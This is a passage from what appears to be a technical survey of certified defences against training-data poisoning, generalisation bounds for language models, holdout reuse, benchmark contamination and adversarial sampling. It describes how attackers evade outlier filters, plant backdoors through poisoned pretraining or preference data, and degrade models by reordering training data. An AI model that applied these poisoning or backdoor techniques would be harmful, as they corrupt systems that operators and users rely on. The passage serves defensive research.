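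The guarantee assumes that some rule in the chosen class, the true rule, labels all clean examples correctly. For each request, the learner finds the fewest errors that any rule in the class can make on the training file while calling the request safe, and the fewest while calling it unsafe. Suppose these minimums are 20 for "safe" and 150 for "unsafe". If the attacker changed at most 149 examples, or 1.49% of the file, the true rule makes at most 149 errors on the file. It must therefore call the request safe, so the prediction "safe" is correct. For another request, the minimums might be 20 and 60. An operator who has to allow for 100 poisoned examples gets no guarantee there and should send the request to a person.

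An attacker within the budget cannot make a guaranteed prediction wrong, but can make the learner abstain on a request the attacker chooses. Balcan and colleagues prove that no learner can give guarantees on a larger set of inputs. Where two rules with few errors disagree, an attacker can produce a file that fits either of them, as in the lock-picking example.

The operator's classifier doesn't meet the main assumption, because human labellers disagree about some requests. Balcan and colleagues extend the method to that case, but with a weaker guarantee. A confident prediction can be wrong, but only if every rule with few errors is also wrong on that input. Large neural networks are so flexible that some network will usually fit the file whichever label the new request is given, so a learner for that class would almost always abstain. The method is better suited to simple classes such as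 linear classifiers, for which Balcan and colleagues give a fast algorithm under certain conditions on the data.

### Filtering out the poison first

Another approach is to remove suspicious examples before training and prove a limit on the harm that the remaining examples can do. Jacob Steinhardt, Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang proposed this in 2017. Their defence discards outliers, such as examples too far from the centre of their class, and they calculate the worst average loss that an attacker could cause with examples that pass the filter. Levine and Feizi note that this limits overall error but does not guarantee any individual prediction.

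An attacker who knows the filter can place poisoned examples just inside its boundary. If the operator calculates the centre from the poisoned data, the attacker can also move the centre. In 2018 the same three researchers published attacks that got past several common filters by clustering poisoned examples so that they no longer looked like outliers. Adding 3% poisoned data raised a spam classifier's error from 3% to 24%.

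In *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, Esfandiari, Gallagher and colleagues (2025) claim that successful poisoning always leaves a statistical trace, even if the attacker has unlimited computing power. Their test runs in polynomial time, but the proof guarantees only that it does better than guessing. On images of traffic signs, it missed poison 1.2 percentage points more often than the best existing detector and raised slightly fewer false alarms.

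The claim applies to a data source that was clean at some earlier time. Without that condition, the lock-picking example rules out any general test, since the same file could come from honest labellers who disagree. Detection slightly better than chance also helps little with a certificate, because the operator needs a limit on how many poisoned examples remain after filtering.

### From certificates back to generalisation bounds

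Certificates can also help bound how far a model's training error lies below its true error. If replacing any one training example changes the model's loss (a numerical measure of error) by at most s on every input, then retraining with one example swapped for a fresh one raises the loss on the removed example by at most s. The retrained model was not trained on the removed example, so its expected loss on that example equals the expected true loss. The expected gap between true and training loss is therefore at most s.

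This argument from stability is old, but it needs a value of s that holds on average over all samples, and nobody can calculate a useful one by hand for most neural networks. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, calculate it for the actual training file with interval methods and then extend it to other files:

1. For various numbers k, certify a value sₖ that holds for every file differing from the actual one in at most k examples.
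2. Discount these values by exp(−βk), for a β fixed in advance, and call the largest discounted value B.
3. The exact quantity that B bounds can change by a factor of at most exp(β) when one example changes. Its value on a random sample is therefore unlikely to be far below its typical value.
4. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected gap is at most B · exp(β√(n ln(1/δ)/2) + nβ²/8).

For n = 10,000, β = 0.01 and 95% confidence, the exponential factor is 3.85. If the loss lies between 0 and 1 and the certified sₖ is (k + 1)/10,000, the largest discounted value is 0.0037, at k = 99, so the expected gap is at most 0.014. Real certificates would usually be looser. The method needs only a few runs of the interval calculation, but one run must allow every example to be replaced and still give a finite limit on the loss.

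Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker tested this on a task close to the operator's, training classifiers to recognise hate speech on Twitter from the internal representations of small language models. The bounds were far tighter than other bounds with a valid proof, but loosened in the image experiments as networks got deeper.

The result limits the average gap over many samples, but not the gap for the one classifier that the operator trained. It also assumes an i.i.d. sample. If an attacker replaced 100 of the 10,000 examples, multiplying the bound by exp(100β), or about 2.7, would account for the replacements, but the corrected bound would still describe classifiers trained on clean data. An operator with a clean held-out sample should keep the 3.22% limit, which applies to its own classifier.

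### What exists for language models

Generated text is harder to certify than a label, because one changed word affects every later word and votes are spread over an enormous number of possible answers. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) have the models vote on one token at a time. All the models then continue from the winning token, and the certificate for the whole text is the smallest of the token certificates.

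Ghitu and Wicker also separate two guarantees. A text is stable if poison within the budget cannot change it, and valid if such poison cannot produce a specified harmful output. Suppose 500 models cast 250 votes for token A, 200 for token B and 50 for a harmful token C. An attacker who changes 26 votes can make B win. Making C win takes 118 changes, or 117 if C wins ties, because the attacker must take 50 votes from A to bring it level with B and then take votes from both. Validity certificates can therefore be much larger than stability certificates when several harmless answers split the vote.

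The largest test of this method used an agent that chooses which tool to call. Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 examples into 500 parts and fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on each. The median certificate was 249 examples, close to the maximum of 250. But the ensemble chose the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% before fine-tuning, so many of its choices could be both wrong and hard to change by poisoning. Training and deploying the 500 models took less than two hours on one graphics processor, but running them one after another took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made answers about six times faster but reduced the median certificate to 163 and accuracy to 54%.

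Each model needed only 100 examples because it had already learned a great deal in pretraining. But all 500 models share that pretraining. If 250 poisoned web pages planted a backdoor at that stage, it could affect every model's vote, and the certificate would not cover it.

In a second experiment, the ensembles had 20 models of 1, 2 or 4 billion parameters, trained on human preferences between answers. Ordinary voting certified that the first token would stay the same on 10% to 46% of prompts if nine examples were changed, and a run-off raised this to between 42% and 62%. The ensembles did better against a real attack that poisoned 10% of the preference data, far more than any of the certificates cover. In the worst case, the attack succeeded 48.9% of the time on a single model and 5.7% on the ensemble. This result is encouraging, but a different attack might succeed more often.

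These certificates cover fine-tuning and preference data, and none of the methods in the table has certified the pretraining of a language model.

| Method | Change covered | Training cost | Largest model certified | Loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partition-and-vote, Levine and Feizi | Any additions or removals; an alteration counts as two | k models, each on 1/k of the data | Small image networks | Large on CIFAR-10: 70.2% accuracy with 50 models, 55.7% with 250 |
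| Token-by-token voting, Ghitu and Wicker | Additions or removals in fine-tuning or preference data | 500 or 20 fine-tuned models | 1 billion parameters with 500 models; 4 billion with 20 | 67% accuracy on tool calls, or 54% with the faster version |
| Random subsets and noise, Rose and Oprea | Replacements, with optional limits on distance and a trigger | 1,000 to 10,000 models | Small image classifiers | Grows with the noise |
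| Private training | Changes to a set number of records | Many noisy training runs | Image classifiers for CIFAR-10 | Usually some, because of the noise |
| Interval bounds | Alterations within a set budget | One model, plus a few times its training time | Small networks, and classifiers on top of language models | None if training is unchanged |
| Exact optimisation, Sosnin and colleagues | Replacements or limited alterations | One model, plus an hour or more of solving | One linear layer, up to 320 examples | None |
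| Robustly-reliable learning, Balcan and colleagues | Any changes to a fraction η of the file | Repeated fitting for each request | Simple classes, such as linear classifiers | Abstains where it has no guarantee |

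## Counting how much independent evidence the sample holds

The operator's margin of 1.22 points assumes 10,000 independent examples. A file of that length can contain much less independent evidence, even if nobody has tampered with it, because similar requests often arrive together and a team that tests many models on the same file gradually fits its choices to it. The effective sample size is the number of independent examples that would carry as much information as the sample.

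### Requests that come in groups

Suppose the operator's export tool saves whole conversations, and the 10,000 requests are 500 conversations of 20 near-identical requests each. The classifier gets all 20 requests in a conversation right or all 20 wrong, so its 200 errors come from ten conversations. Line 3 of the derivation then fails for single requests, but it holds for conversations if the operator drew those independently. With n = 500, the margin is √(ln 20/1,000), or 5.47 points, and the limit on the true error rises from 3.22% to 7.47%. The tighter relative-entropy inequality gives a limit of 3.93%, up from 2.36% for 10,000 independent requests.

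This calculation is safe however strongly the requests within a conversation depend on each other, because Hoeffding's inequality requires only that each conversation's error rate lie between 0 and 1. Unequal conversation lengths reduce the guaranteed effective sample size, because the long conversations dominate the average. With 250 conversations of 38 requests and 250 of two, it falls from 500 to 276.

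Counting conversations is too cautious if the requests in each one differ. Let ρ be the correlation between the classifier's errors on two requests from the same conversation. The variance of the measured error rate is then 1 + 19ρ times what it would be for independent requests. Survey statisticians call this factor the design effect. At ρ = 0.1 it is 2.9, so the file gives about as much information about the error rate as 3,450 independent requests. But the operator has to estimate ρ from the same file, so a margin based on 3,450 is approximate.

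If the requests within each conversation are near-identical, labelling one from each conversation gives the same 5.47-point margin with a twentieth of the labels. The other 9,500 labels would be better used on new conversations, because labelling one request from each of 10,000 conversations brings the margin back to 1.22 points.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* that independence depends on how one samples from a set, not on whether the items in it are similar. If the operator draws 10,000 single requests at random from a log, the 1.22-point margin holds for the error rate on that log, even if the log consists of long conversations. However, the log is itself a sample of the traffic. If it contains a million requests from only 500 conversations, the margin between the log and future conversations is still 5.47 points,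 and drawing more requests from the log doesn't reduce it.

Each conversation also has to go entirely into the training data or entirely into the held-out data. If ten of its requests go into training and ten into the held-out file, the classifier has in effect been trained on the held-out answers.

### Dependence that fades with time

Traffic often has no clear groups. Requests about an election, for example, arrive close together and then become rarer, so each request resembles its neighbours more than requests from a month later. Mixing conditions describe how fast this dependence fades. The coefficient β(a) measures the dependence between all examples up to some moment and all those at least a examples later. It is the total variation distance between the actual joint distribution of these two sets and the one they would have if they were independent.

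The statistician Bin Yu used such coefficients in 1994 to reduce dependent data to the independent case. For one fixed classifier, her block method works as follows:

1. Cut the file, in order of arrival, into 2μ blocks of a examples. The operator's file gives 500 blocks of 20, so μ is 250.
2. Keep every other block, which leaves a gap of 20 requests between neighbours.
3. Replace these blocks with independent ones that have the same distribution. This changes the probability of any event by at most (μ − 1)β(a).
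4. Apply Hoeffding's inequality to the μ block averages, and do the same for the blocks left out. If the error rate on the whole file is ε below R, it is at least ε below R in one of the two halves. The probability of this is at most 2exp(−2με²) + 2(μ − 1)β(a).

If β halves with each additional request, β(20) is about one in a million and the margin at 95% confidence is 8.6 points. If β(a) falls only as 1/a², the second term exceeds 1 for blocks of 20 and the bound guarantees nothing. Blocks of 100 give a usable bound, but each half then holds only 50 blocks, so the margin widens to 19.8 points. Mehryar Mohri and Afshin Rostamizadeh later used the same block method to obtain bounds for whole classes of models.

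The operator must assume that the distribution does not drift and that β fades at a known rate. The second assumption is hard to check because β covers every possible event and the operator sees only one run of the process. Suppose the traffic switches about once a year between two states, and the classifier makes errors much more often in one of them. A file collected over a month will probably come from a single state. Its requests may look almost independent, and the file would contain no sign of the other state. There are methods for estimating such coefficients, but Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, think it is unclear how best to apply them to neural networks.

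*Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data* (Kavian, Zaidi and Sefidgaran, 2026) shows how slow mixing weakens a generalisation guarantee for models that predict the next token. It assumes N independent sequences of T tokens, in which each token depends only on a limited number of previous ones. The mixing time τ(δ) is the number of steps after which any two starting points lead to distributions within δ of each other. The upper bound on the expected gap between training and test loss is proportional to √(τₘᵢₙ/(NT)), where τₘᵢₙ is the smallest value of τ(δ)·((2 − δ)/(1 − δ))² over all δ. For independent tokens, τₘᵢₙ is 4. If it takes 20 tokens to bring any two starting points within 0.5 of each other, τₘᵢₙ could be as high as 180, and the same bound would then require 45 times as many tokens as it would if they were independent.

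A longer context weakens the guarantee, because changing one token affects the prediction of that token and of every later token whose context includes it. On short stories and a real-world time series, Kavian and colleagues found that longer contexts lowered both training and test loss, but usually lowered training loss more. On the time series, using more than about 24 hours of history gave no statistically supported improvement. Their bound also contains the mutual information between the training data and the model, which is hard to calculate, so the bound is better suited to comparing settings than to producing a margin.

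### Bounds for language models

In text, almost every token depends on the ones before it. Lotfi and colleagues avoided this dependence by treating whole documents as the examples, and used a compression bound to obtain the first bounds for large language models below the level of random guessing. Their loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, can be arbitrarily large, so they limited it by mixing a small share of uniform guessing into every prediction.

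Bounds that count each document as one independent sample work poorly because there are too few documents. Modern language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents, according to *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025). A useful bound therefore required compressing a model more than a hundredfold, and models compressed that much wrote ungrammatical text.

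The second paper by Lotfi's group counts tokens instead, using Azuma's inequality. For each token, it subtracts the actual loss from the expected loss given all the earlier tokens. This difference averages zero whatever those tokens were, so its running total is a martingale, like a gambler's winnings in a fair game where each stake may depend on earlier results.

Line 3 of the operator's derivation used independence to split the expectation of a product. The proof of Azuma's inequality instead works backwards from the last token. Given all the earlier tokens, the last factor averages at most exp(λ²Δ²/8), where Δ is the range of the loss, so the proof can replace that factor with this bound and move to the previous token. The result has the same form as Hoeffding's inequality, but n counts tokens.

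This works because the bound instead limits the model's expected loss averaged over the contexts in the training data, with a new next token drawn for each context from the true distribution. The bound does not cover contexts missing from the data, so it gives no guarantee for text the model generates, where each new token creates a context that may never have occurred in training.

For the operator's 500 conversations, Azuma's inequality shows with 95% confidence that the classifier's average probability of error is at most 3.22%, where the probability for each request is conditional on the earlier ones. This bound holds however dependent the requests are. But after the first request in a conversation, the probability of error on each of the next 19 is almost exactly 0 or 1, so the average mostly describes conversations the operator has already seen. For new conversations, the bound is still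 7.47%.

Lotfi and colleagues argue that the guarantee is more informative for text, because many different words can follow the same context, especially at the start of a sentence. They estimated the bounded quantity for GPT-2 models of several sizes and found that it had a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other tasks. This is weak evidence because the models all come from one family, and anything that improves with size would correlate with accuracy. The guarantee fits antibody design better, since biologists start from a known sequence and use a model to choose which changes to make.

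Their best-known results are for LLaMA 2 models compressed to 2 bits per parameter and measured on 1.2 trillion tokens:

| Model | Limit on loss, bits per token | Limit on error in guessing the next token |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 4.28 | 47.5% |
| 13 billion parameters | 4.51 | 47.9% |
| 70 billion parameters | 6.39 | 58.3% |
| Random guessing | 14.97 | 99.99% |

The largest model has the worst limit because the compression formula gives a wider margin to models with a larger compressed size. At 2 bits per parameter, the smallest model takes about 14 billion bits and has a margin of 6.4 points on its error rate. The largest takes 140 billion bits and has a margin of 20.1 points.

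Work from 2025 and 2026 has made these bounds tighter. Finzi and colleagues replaced Azuma's inequality with one that takes account of how much the loss actually varies. Let C be the compressed size of the model per training token, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), and let V be the number of possible tokens. The limit on the loss is then the training loss plus

C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + q,

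where Σ measures the variation in the loss, √(2C) pays for mixing in uniform guesses, and q is the loss added by compression. The largest term used to grow with √C and now grows with C, which is a smaller number whenever C is below 1.

In their example, a model has one parameter for every 20 training tokens, 3 bits per parameter and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. C is then about 1/9, and the four terms add up to about 1.8 nats per token. The training loss is around 2 nats, and the bound would become vacuous at about 11. The guarantee is far better than random guessing but allows the loss on redrawn tokens to be nearly twice the training loss. On the Pythia family of open models, the bound improved with size, though Finzi and colleagues left out the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, because it did not compress properly.

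*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) reduced C by encoding a model's training instead of its parameters. At each step, a student model generates candidate training samples and a teacher trained on real data picks one. Anyone who knows the student's starting point and random seed can regenerate the samples, so the code only needs to record which ones the teacher picked. Each choice takes few bits when the student and teacher nearly agree.

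This brings the size of a typical model close to 1 bit per parameter. With 20 training tokens per parameter and a vocabulary of 50,000, the terms C ln V and √(2C) add up to about 0.6 nats at 1 bit per parameter, compared with 2.0 at 4 bits. In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, the new bounds improved as models grew and were tighter than those from 4-bit compression, even assuming that the compression lost no accuracy. However, the guarantee covers the student and not the teacher, so an operator with a finished model would first have to train a student to imitate it.

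None of these results extends the guarantee to new contexts, which would require an assumption about how documents arise. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber, 2026) assumes that documents are independent and that their next-token probabilities combine a part common to all text with a part specific to each document. A transformer learns the common part from many documents and the specific part from a single long one. The paper presents this model of text as a starting point for analysis, since it is too simple to generate realistic text.

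According to *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026), longer samples can sometimes be exponentially more efficient than more samples for a fixed number of tokens. A longer text helps if its later tokens add something new. The later requests in the operator's 500 conversations repeated the first one, so those conversations do not contradict the result.

### Testing many models on one file

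A held-out file also loses value when a team uses it repeatedly. The union bound applies only if the list of versions is fixed in advance, but teams usually look at the scores before deciding what to try next.

Suppose a team submits 1,000 classifiers that guess at random and learns how each one scores on the 10,000 held-out requests. The scores are typically within half a point of 50%. The team reverses the answers of every classifier that scored below 50% and combines all 1,000 by majority vote. The combined classifier is right on about 60% of the held-out requests, but on only half of new ones. This ten-point gap exceeds the 2.23-point margin for 1,000 versions listed in advance because that margin doesn't cover the combined classifier, which was not on the list. With 10,000 random classifiers, accuracy on the held-out requests would be about 79%.

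The operator can correct for this by counting how much information the team received. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, observe that if all the replies together fit into k bits, there are at most 2ᵏ possible sets of replies. The team could therefore have ended with at most 2ᵏ different models, so the margin is the same as for a model compressed to k bits. For the operator's file at 95% confidence:

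- Ten pass-or-fail answers give a margin of 2.23 points.
- A hundred pass-or-fail answers give 6.0 points.
- A hundred exact error counts, at about 13.3 bits each, give 21.5 points.

If the operator stops answering after the fifth failure, a hundred pass-or-fail answers have fewer than 80 million possible sequences, and the margin is only 3.25 points. Splitting the file into ten fresh files of 1,000 would give each a margin of 3.87 points, so ten pass-or-fail answers from the whole file are better. These results hold only if the team learns nothing else about the file.

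Adding noise to the replies works for another reason. In *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014), the noise makes the replies differentially private, so the team cannot fit its next model closely to the file. The table gives the sample sizes their results require to estimate m error rates, each to within τ, omitting constants.

| How the team chooses what to test | Sample needed |
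|---|---|
| Everything fixed in advance | (log m)/τ² |
| Adaptively, with exact replies | Proportional to m |
| Adaptively, with noise added to each reply | √m (log m)^(3/2)/τ^(5/2) |
| In r rounds, each fixed before it starts | r(log m)/τ² |

The worst-case error grows roughly with the square root of the number of questions when the replies are exact, and with about the fifth root when noise is added, though later proofs have improved on the fifth-root rate. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no method can accurately answer more than about n² adaptive questions from a sample of size n in a feasible amount of computing time.

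The reusable holdout, which Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2015, gives out even less information. The team works freely with the training data but can reach the held-out file only through an algorithm called Thresholdout:

1. The team submits a model, and the algorithm compares its error on the training data with its error on the held-out file.
2. If the two are close, the algorithm confirms this and reveals nothing else.
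3. If they differ by more than a threshold, which is itself slightly random, the algorithm returns the held-out error with noise added.
4. Each reply of the second kind uses up part of a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the operator needs a new file.

The number of models the team can check grows exponentially with the size of the file, provided that the number of models that overfit grows no faster than the square of the file's size. These growth rates leave out constants, so a file of 10,000 requests does not necessarily allow 100 million overfitted models. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) describes an alternative that returns only yes-or-no answers and can test a wider range of hypotheses.

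The danger also arises in practice. In competitions run by the company Kaggle, participants see their scores on one test set many times before a final evaluation on another. Dwork and colleagues noted in 2014 that comparing scores on the two sets often revealed significant overfitting to the first.

### Test problems in the training data

Public test sets can also get into training data without anyone choosing models by their score. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from 12 open-source projects that AI companies widely used to measure progress. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit in which OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each problem. Each of the three reproduced the original fix or details of the problem text for at least some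 problems. Google's model did so for one problem when given only the problem's ID.

GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Some required names that do not appear in the problem description, and in one case the model's reasoning included details from the project's release notes. This shows that the models had seen some of the material, but OpenAI did not estimate how much this had raised their scores.

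Flawed tests had the opposite effect and made the measured error rate too high. OpenAI examined 138 problems that one of its models often failed, and found serious faults in at least 59.4% of them, mostly tests that reject correct solutions. Nobody knows whether this effect was larger than the one that made the error rate too low.

Even without these faults, 500 problems would give a margin of 5.47 points, only slightly less than the 6-point rise in the best score over six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. Comparing two models on the same problems is more precise than this margin suggests. The problems also come in groups, so for a claim about new software projects there are at most 12 independent examples, and the margin is at least 35 points.

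The fewer held-out examples leak into the training data, the less they loosen a bound. Suppose 100 of the operator's 10,000 held-out requests leaked, for reasons unrelated to the classifier's errors. The limit is then 3.25%, the same as if an attacker had added 100 requests. The operator needs to know only how many requests leaked, not which ones. If half the held-out requests leaked, the limit would be 5.73%, and if all of them did, there would be no bound. Near-copies of held-out requests in the training data also count as leaks.

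OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, and then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. The faults that matter most for an upper limit on error are tests that check too little and pass incomplete solutions. OpenAI's automated review found such tests in 4.1% of the 731 public tasks, and its human reviewers found them in 9.4%. The best pass rate was 80.3%, an error of 19.7%. Adding 9.4 points for these tests and a margin of 4.5 points gives a limit of 33.6%, if the tasks are independent and none has leaked into the training data.

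## Protecting the random choice of examples from interference

The operator's held-out file can be misleading even if an auditor checks all 10,000 requests and finds every one genuine and correctly labelled. The bound is guaranteed only if the requests were drawn at random, and somebody may have influenced the draw. That could be an employee who runs the sampling script, the supplier of a random number library, or a user who notices which requests reach human reviewers. An attacker can also damage a model during training by controlling only the order in which it sees its examples.

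### How few replacements make a sample bad

Suppose that 1% of random training samples are bad in some way that suits an attacker. From these samples, for example, the learner might produce a classifier that passes one particular unsafe request. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, proved that an attacker who sees the sample can make it bad almost every time by replacing a small share of the examples with other genuine, correctly labelled ones. With 10,000 draws, about 300 replacements are enough:

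1. For any sample, let D be the smallest number of examples that the attacker has to replace to make it bad. D is 0 if the sample is already bad.
2. Replacing one example changes D by at most 1. McDiarmid's inequality, a generalisation of Hoeffding's, applies to any such quantity. The probability that D is at least t below its mean is at most exp(−2t²/n), and the same limit holds for t above the mean.
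3. At t = 152 and n = 10,000, this limit is just under 1%. If the mean of D were 152 or more, D would be 0 in less than 1% of samples. But D is 0 in 1% of them, so its mean is below 152.
4. D is 152 or more above its mean in less than 1% of samples. In the other 99%, fewer than 304 replacements are enough.

Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. Almost every sample is close to any set of samples that is not extremely improbable, so making bad samples rarer gives little protection. If only one sample in a million were bad, about 415 replacements would still be enough to produce a bad sample 99% of the time. The number of replacements needed grows with the square root of n, so for a million draws the attacker needs about 3,000, or 0.3% of the sample.

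These numbers are upper limits on what the attacker needs, and some properties are much easier to change. The attacker also has to see the whole sample before choosing replacements, and the proof gives no fast way to find the right ones. The attack can still work if the learner makes random choices, because the attacker can aim for samples from which most training runs would produce the fault.

The operator's held-out measurement is safer than its training. The correction η applies whether an attacker's replacements are false or genuine. If an attacker had replaced 300 of the 10,000 held-out requests, the limit on true error would be 2% + 3% + 1.22% = 6.22%. For training data, however, the result means that checking every label does not rule out targeted poisoning.

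### Attackers who cannot see what comes next

In p-tampering, the attacker gains control of each example independently with probability p. The attacker can replace a controlled example with another correctly labelled one, knowing the earlier examples but not the later ones. Mahloujifar and colleagues recount earlier work showing that such an attacker can always raise a deterministic learner's error on a known target by an amount of order p, provided the initial error is not negligible.

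This guaranteed gain is much smaller than an increase from 1% to 99% because it has to hold even when the outcome depends on a single fair coin toss. If the attacker has a 1% chance of controlling that toss, the probability of heads rises only from 50% to 50.5%. The guaranteed gain is therefore only of order p, the attacker's chance of controlling each toss. If the outcome instead depends on the majority of 10,000 tosses, the same attacker controls about 100 of them and can raise the probability of a majority of heads to about 84%. Many learners respond to tampering more like the majority than like the single toss.

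Someone who can interfere with 1% of the draws as they happen has less power than someone who can revise 1% of a finished file. This gives an operator a reason to keep the sample hidden until the draw is complete.

### When the adversary watches the sampling

The operator might also sample requests for review as they arrive. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev (2019), in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling*, study this as a game. In each round the adversary submits an item, the sampler decides at random whether to keep it, and the adversary sees the updated sample before submitting the next. The adversary never alters the sample directly, unlike Blanc and Valiant's adaptive adversary, which alters a finished one. In practice, a user might learn from a slow reply, or from a reviewer later suspending the account, that a request was sampled.

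The game covers two standard sampling methods. Bernoulli sampling keeps each item with a fixed probability. Reservoir sampling always holds k items. It keeps the first k, then admits the i-th item with probability k/i and discards a random item from the sample to make room.

The adversary can defeat Bernoulli sampling completely if the items are numbers between 0 and 1. It submits 0.5 first. If the sampler keeps 0.5, the adversary submits only larger numbers from then on, and if not, only smaller ones. Each later number is the midpoint of the remaining range. For example, if the sampler keeps 0.5, rejects 0.75, keeps 0.625 and rejects 0.6875, the two numbers in the sample are the two smallest of the four. The sample always consists of the smallest numbers submitted, because each new number is larger than everything already in the sample and smaller than everything the sampler has rejected.

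Suppose the operator samples 1% of a million requests, and the adversary can set each request's risk score in this way. The sample then contains the 10,000 or so requests with the lowest scores, so a threshold separates their scores from all the others. If every request was safe, a classifier that flags scores above this threshold makes no errors on the sample but wrongly flags the other 99% of the stream.

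Threshold rules have a VC dimension of only 1, because no threshold can flag the lower of two scores without also flagging the higher. If the adversary had fixed the whole stream in advance, a modest sample would have represented it well for every threshold at once. A low VC dimension therefore does not protect against an adversary that reacts to the sampling.

The adversary may not be malicious or even a person. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (Woodruff and Zhou, 2026) gives the example of a network monitor whose alerts trigger rerouting, which changes the traffic it measures next. The operator has a similar feedback loop if reviewers block a type of request they found in the sample and users respond by rephrasing it.

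### The sample size that restores the guarantee

The attack with numbers needs very high precision. Each round halves the range, so the millionth number has about a million binary digits. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev also give an attack that needs fewer digits, but for a stream of a million items it still uses numbers of about 1,650 binary digits. A score stored in 32 bits gives the adversary far fewer values to choose from.

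They prove that for a finite class of M classifiers, reservoir sampling remains representative against any adaptive adversary if

k ≥ 2(ln M + ln(2/δ))/ε².

With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier's error rate on the sample is then within ε of its error rate on the whole stream. For one fixed classifier, watching the sample helps the adversary little, because the adversary must submit each request before the sampler decides whether to keep it. Whatever the adversary submits, the expected change in the suitably scaled gap between the two error rates is zero, so the scaled gap is a martingale. A union bound then extends the result to all M classifiers. The usual VC argument fails here because it relies on counting the ways to label a fixed set of points, and these points depend on earlier random choices.

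The table gives margins for a sample of 10,000 at 95% confidence. The middle column uses the ordinary union bound for a random draw that nobody can react to.

| Classifiers covered | Ordinary random draw | Adversary watches the sample |
|---|---|---|
| One, fixed in advance | 1.22 points | 2.72 points |
| 1,000, listed in advance | 2.23 points | 4.60 points |
| All thresholds on a 32-bit score | 3.55 points | 7.19 points |
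| Linear classifiers with ten 32-bit weights | 10.6 points | 21.2 points |

The margin roughly doubles, so keeping it unchanged requires about four times as many labels. Part of the increase is because the formula covers errors in both directions. The right-hand column also applies only to the sampled stream, so a claim about later traffic needs further assumptions.

A reservoir needs to be only slightly larger to stay representative at every moment. The extra terms in the sample size are of order ln(1/ε) and ln ln n, where n is the length of the stream. For a stream of a million examples, ln ln n is about 2.6.

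### Littlestone dimension

The number of classifiers in a class is a crude measure of whether sampling is safe, since sampling can be safe even for an infinite class. Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues (2021) showed in *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* that a sample of limited size can represent an adaptive stream of any length if and only if the class has a finite Littlestone dimension.

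The Littlestone dimension also comes from a game. An adversary shows a learner one point at a time, the learner guesses its label, and the adversary announces the correct one. Some model in the class must fit all the announced labels. The dimension is the number of mistakes the adversary can force on the best possible learner. *Robust Streaming, Sampling, and a Perspective on Online Learning* (Dogariu and Yu, 2023) defines it as the depth of the deepest complete tree in which each branching point is an input, the two branches are its possible labels, and every path from top to bottom fits some model in the class.

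For thresholds on a line, the adversary shows the midpoint of the range where the threshold could still lie and announces the label that the learner did not guess. It can do this forever with real numbers, so the Littlestone dimension is infinite although the VC dimension is 1. With a 32-bit score, it can force only 32 mistakes. There are also infinitely many straight lines in a plane, but a learner that has to say whether each point lies on a hidden line can identify the line from any two points on it, so the Littlestone dimension is only 2.

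If the Littlestone dimension is d, a sample of order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² is enough. This is the usual formula for an ordinary random sample, with the Littlestone dimension in place of the VC dimension, and both Bernoulli and reservoir sampling achieve it. If d is infinite, no method that keeps a vanishing share of the stream can succeed in general. Linear classifiers with real-valued weights have infinite d because they include thresholds. Computers store weights with finite precision, which makes the class finite, and the table shows the resulting sample sizes.

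Alon and colleagues assume that the adversary cannot predict the sampler's random choices, so the operator has to keep the sampler's seed secret until requests have stopped arriving. The same is true of Blanc and Valiant's subsampling.

### Attacks on the order of training data

Most neural networks learn by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the model after each small batch of examples. Changing the order of the batches can change the result. Suppose a model has one parameter, which starts at 0. Batch A moves it halfway towards 1 and batch B moves it halfway towards −1. Training on A and then B leaves the parameter at −0.25, and training in the reverse order leaves it at 0.25. Random order makes such effects largely cancel out over a long run.

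*Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2021) showed that an attacker could exploit this without changing any example. The attacker controls the path between storage and training, perhaps through the file system or the data-loading software. It trains its own small model on the same batches, uses that model to rank examples by how badly it predicts them, and supplies the examples in a harmful order, such as easiest first.

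On CIFAR-10, normal training gave 90.5% test accuracy. Reordering whole batches lowered this to between 78% and 80%. Moving examples between batches lowered it to between 26% and 31%, and the models reached that accuracy during the first pass through the data, when the attacker was only observing. After that pass, they did no better than guessing. The effect depended on the task, since reordering whole batches barely affected a news classifier.

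The same attacker could plant a backdoor by picking genuine examples that together affected the model much as poisoned ones would. The trigger worked 91% of the time on average when the attacker could see the model and 68% when the attacker could not, compared with 99% for ordinary poisoning. The results varied widely between runs. An operator testing the model on a clean held-out sample would notice a 60-point loss of accuracy, but probably not a backdoor.

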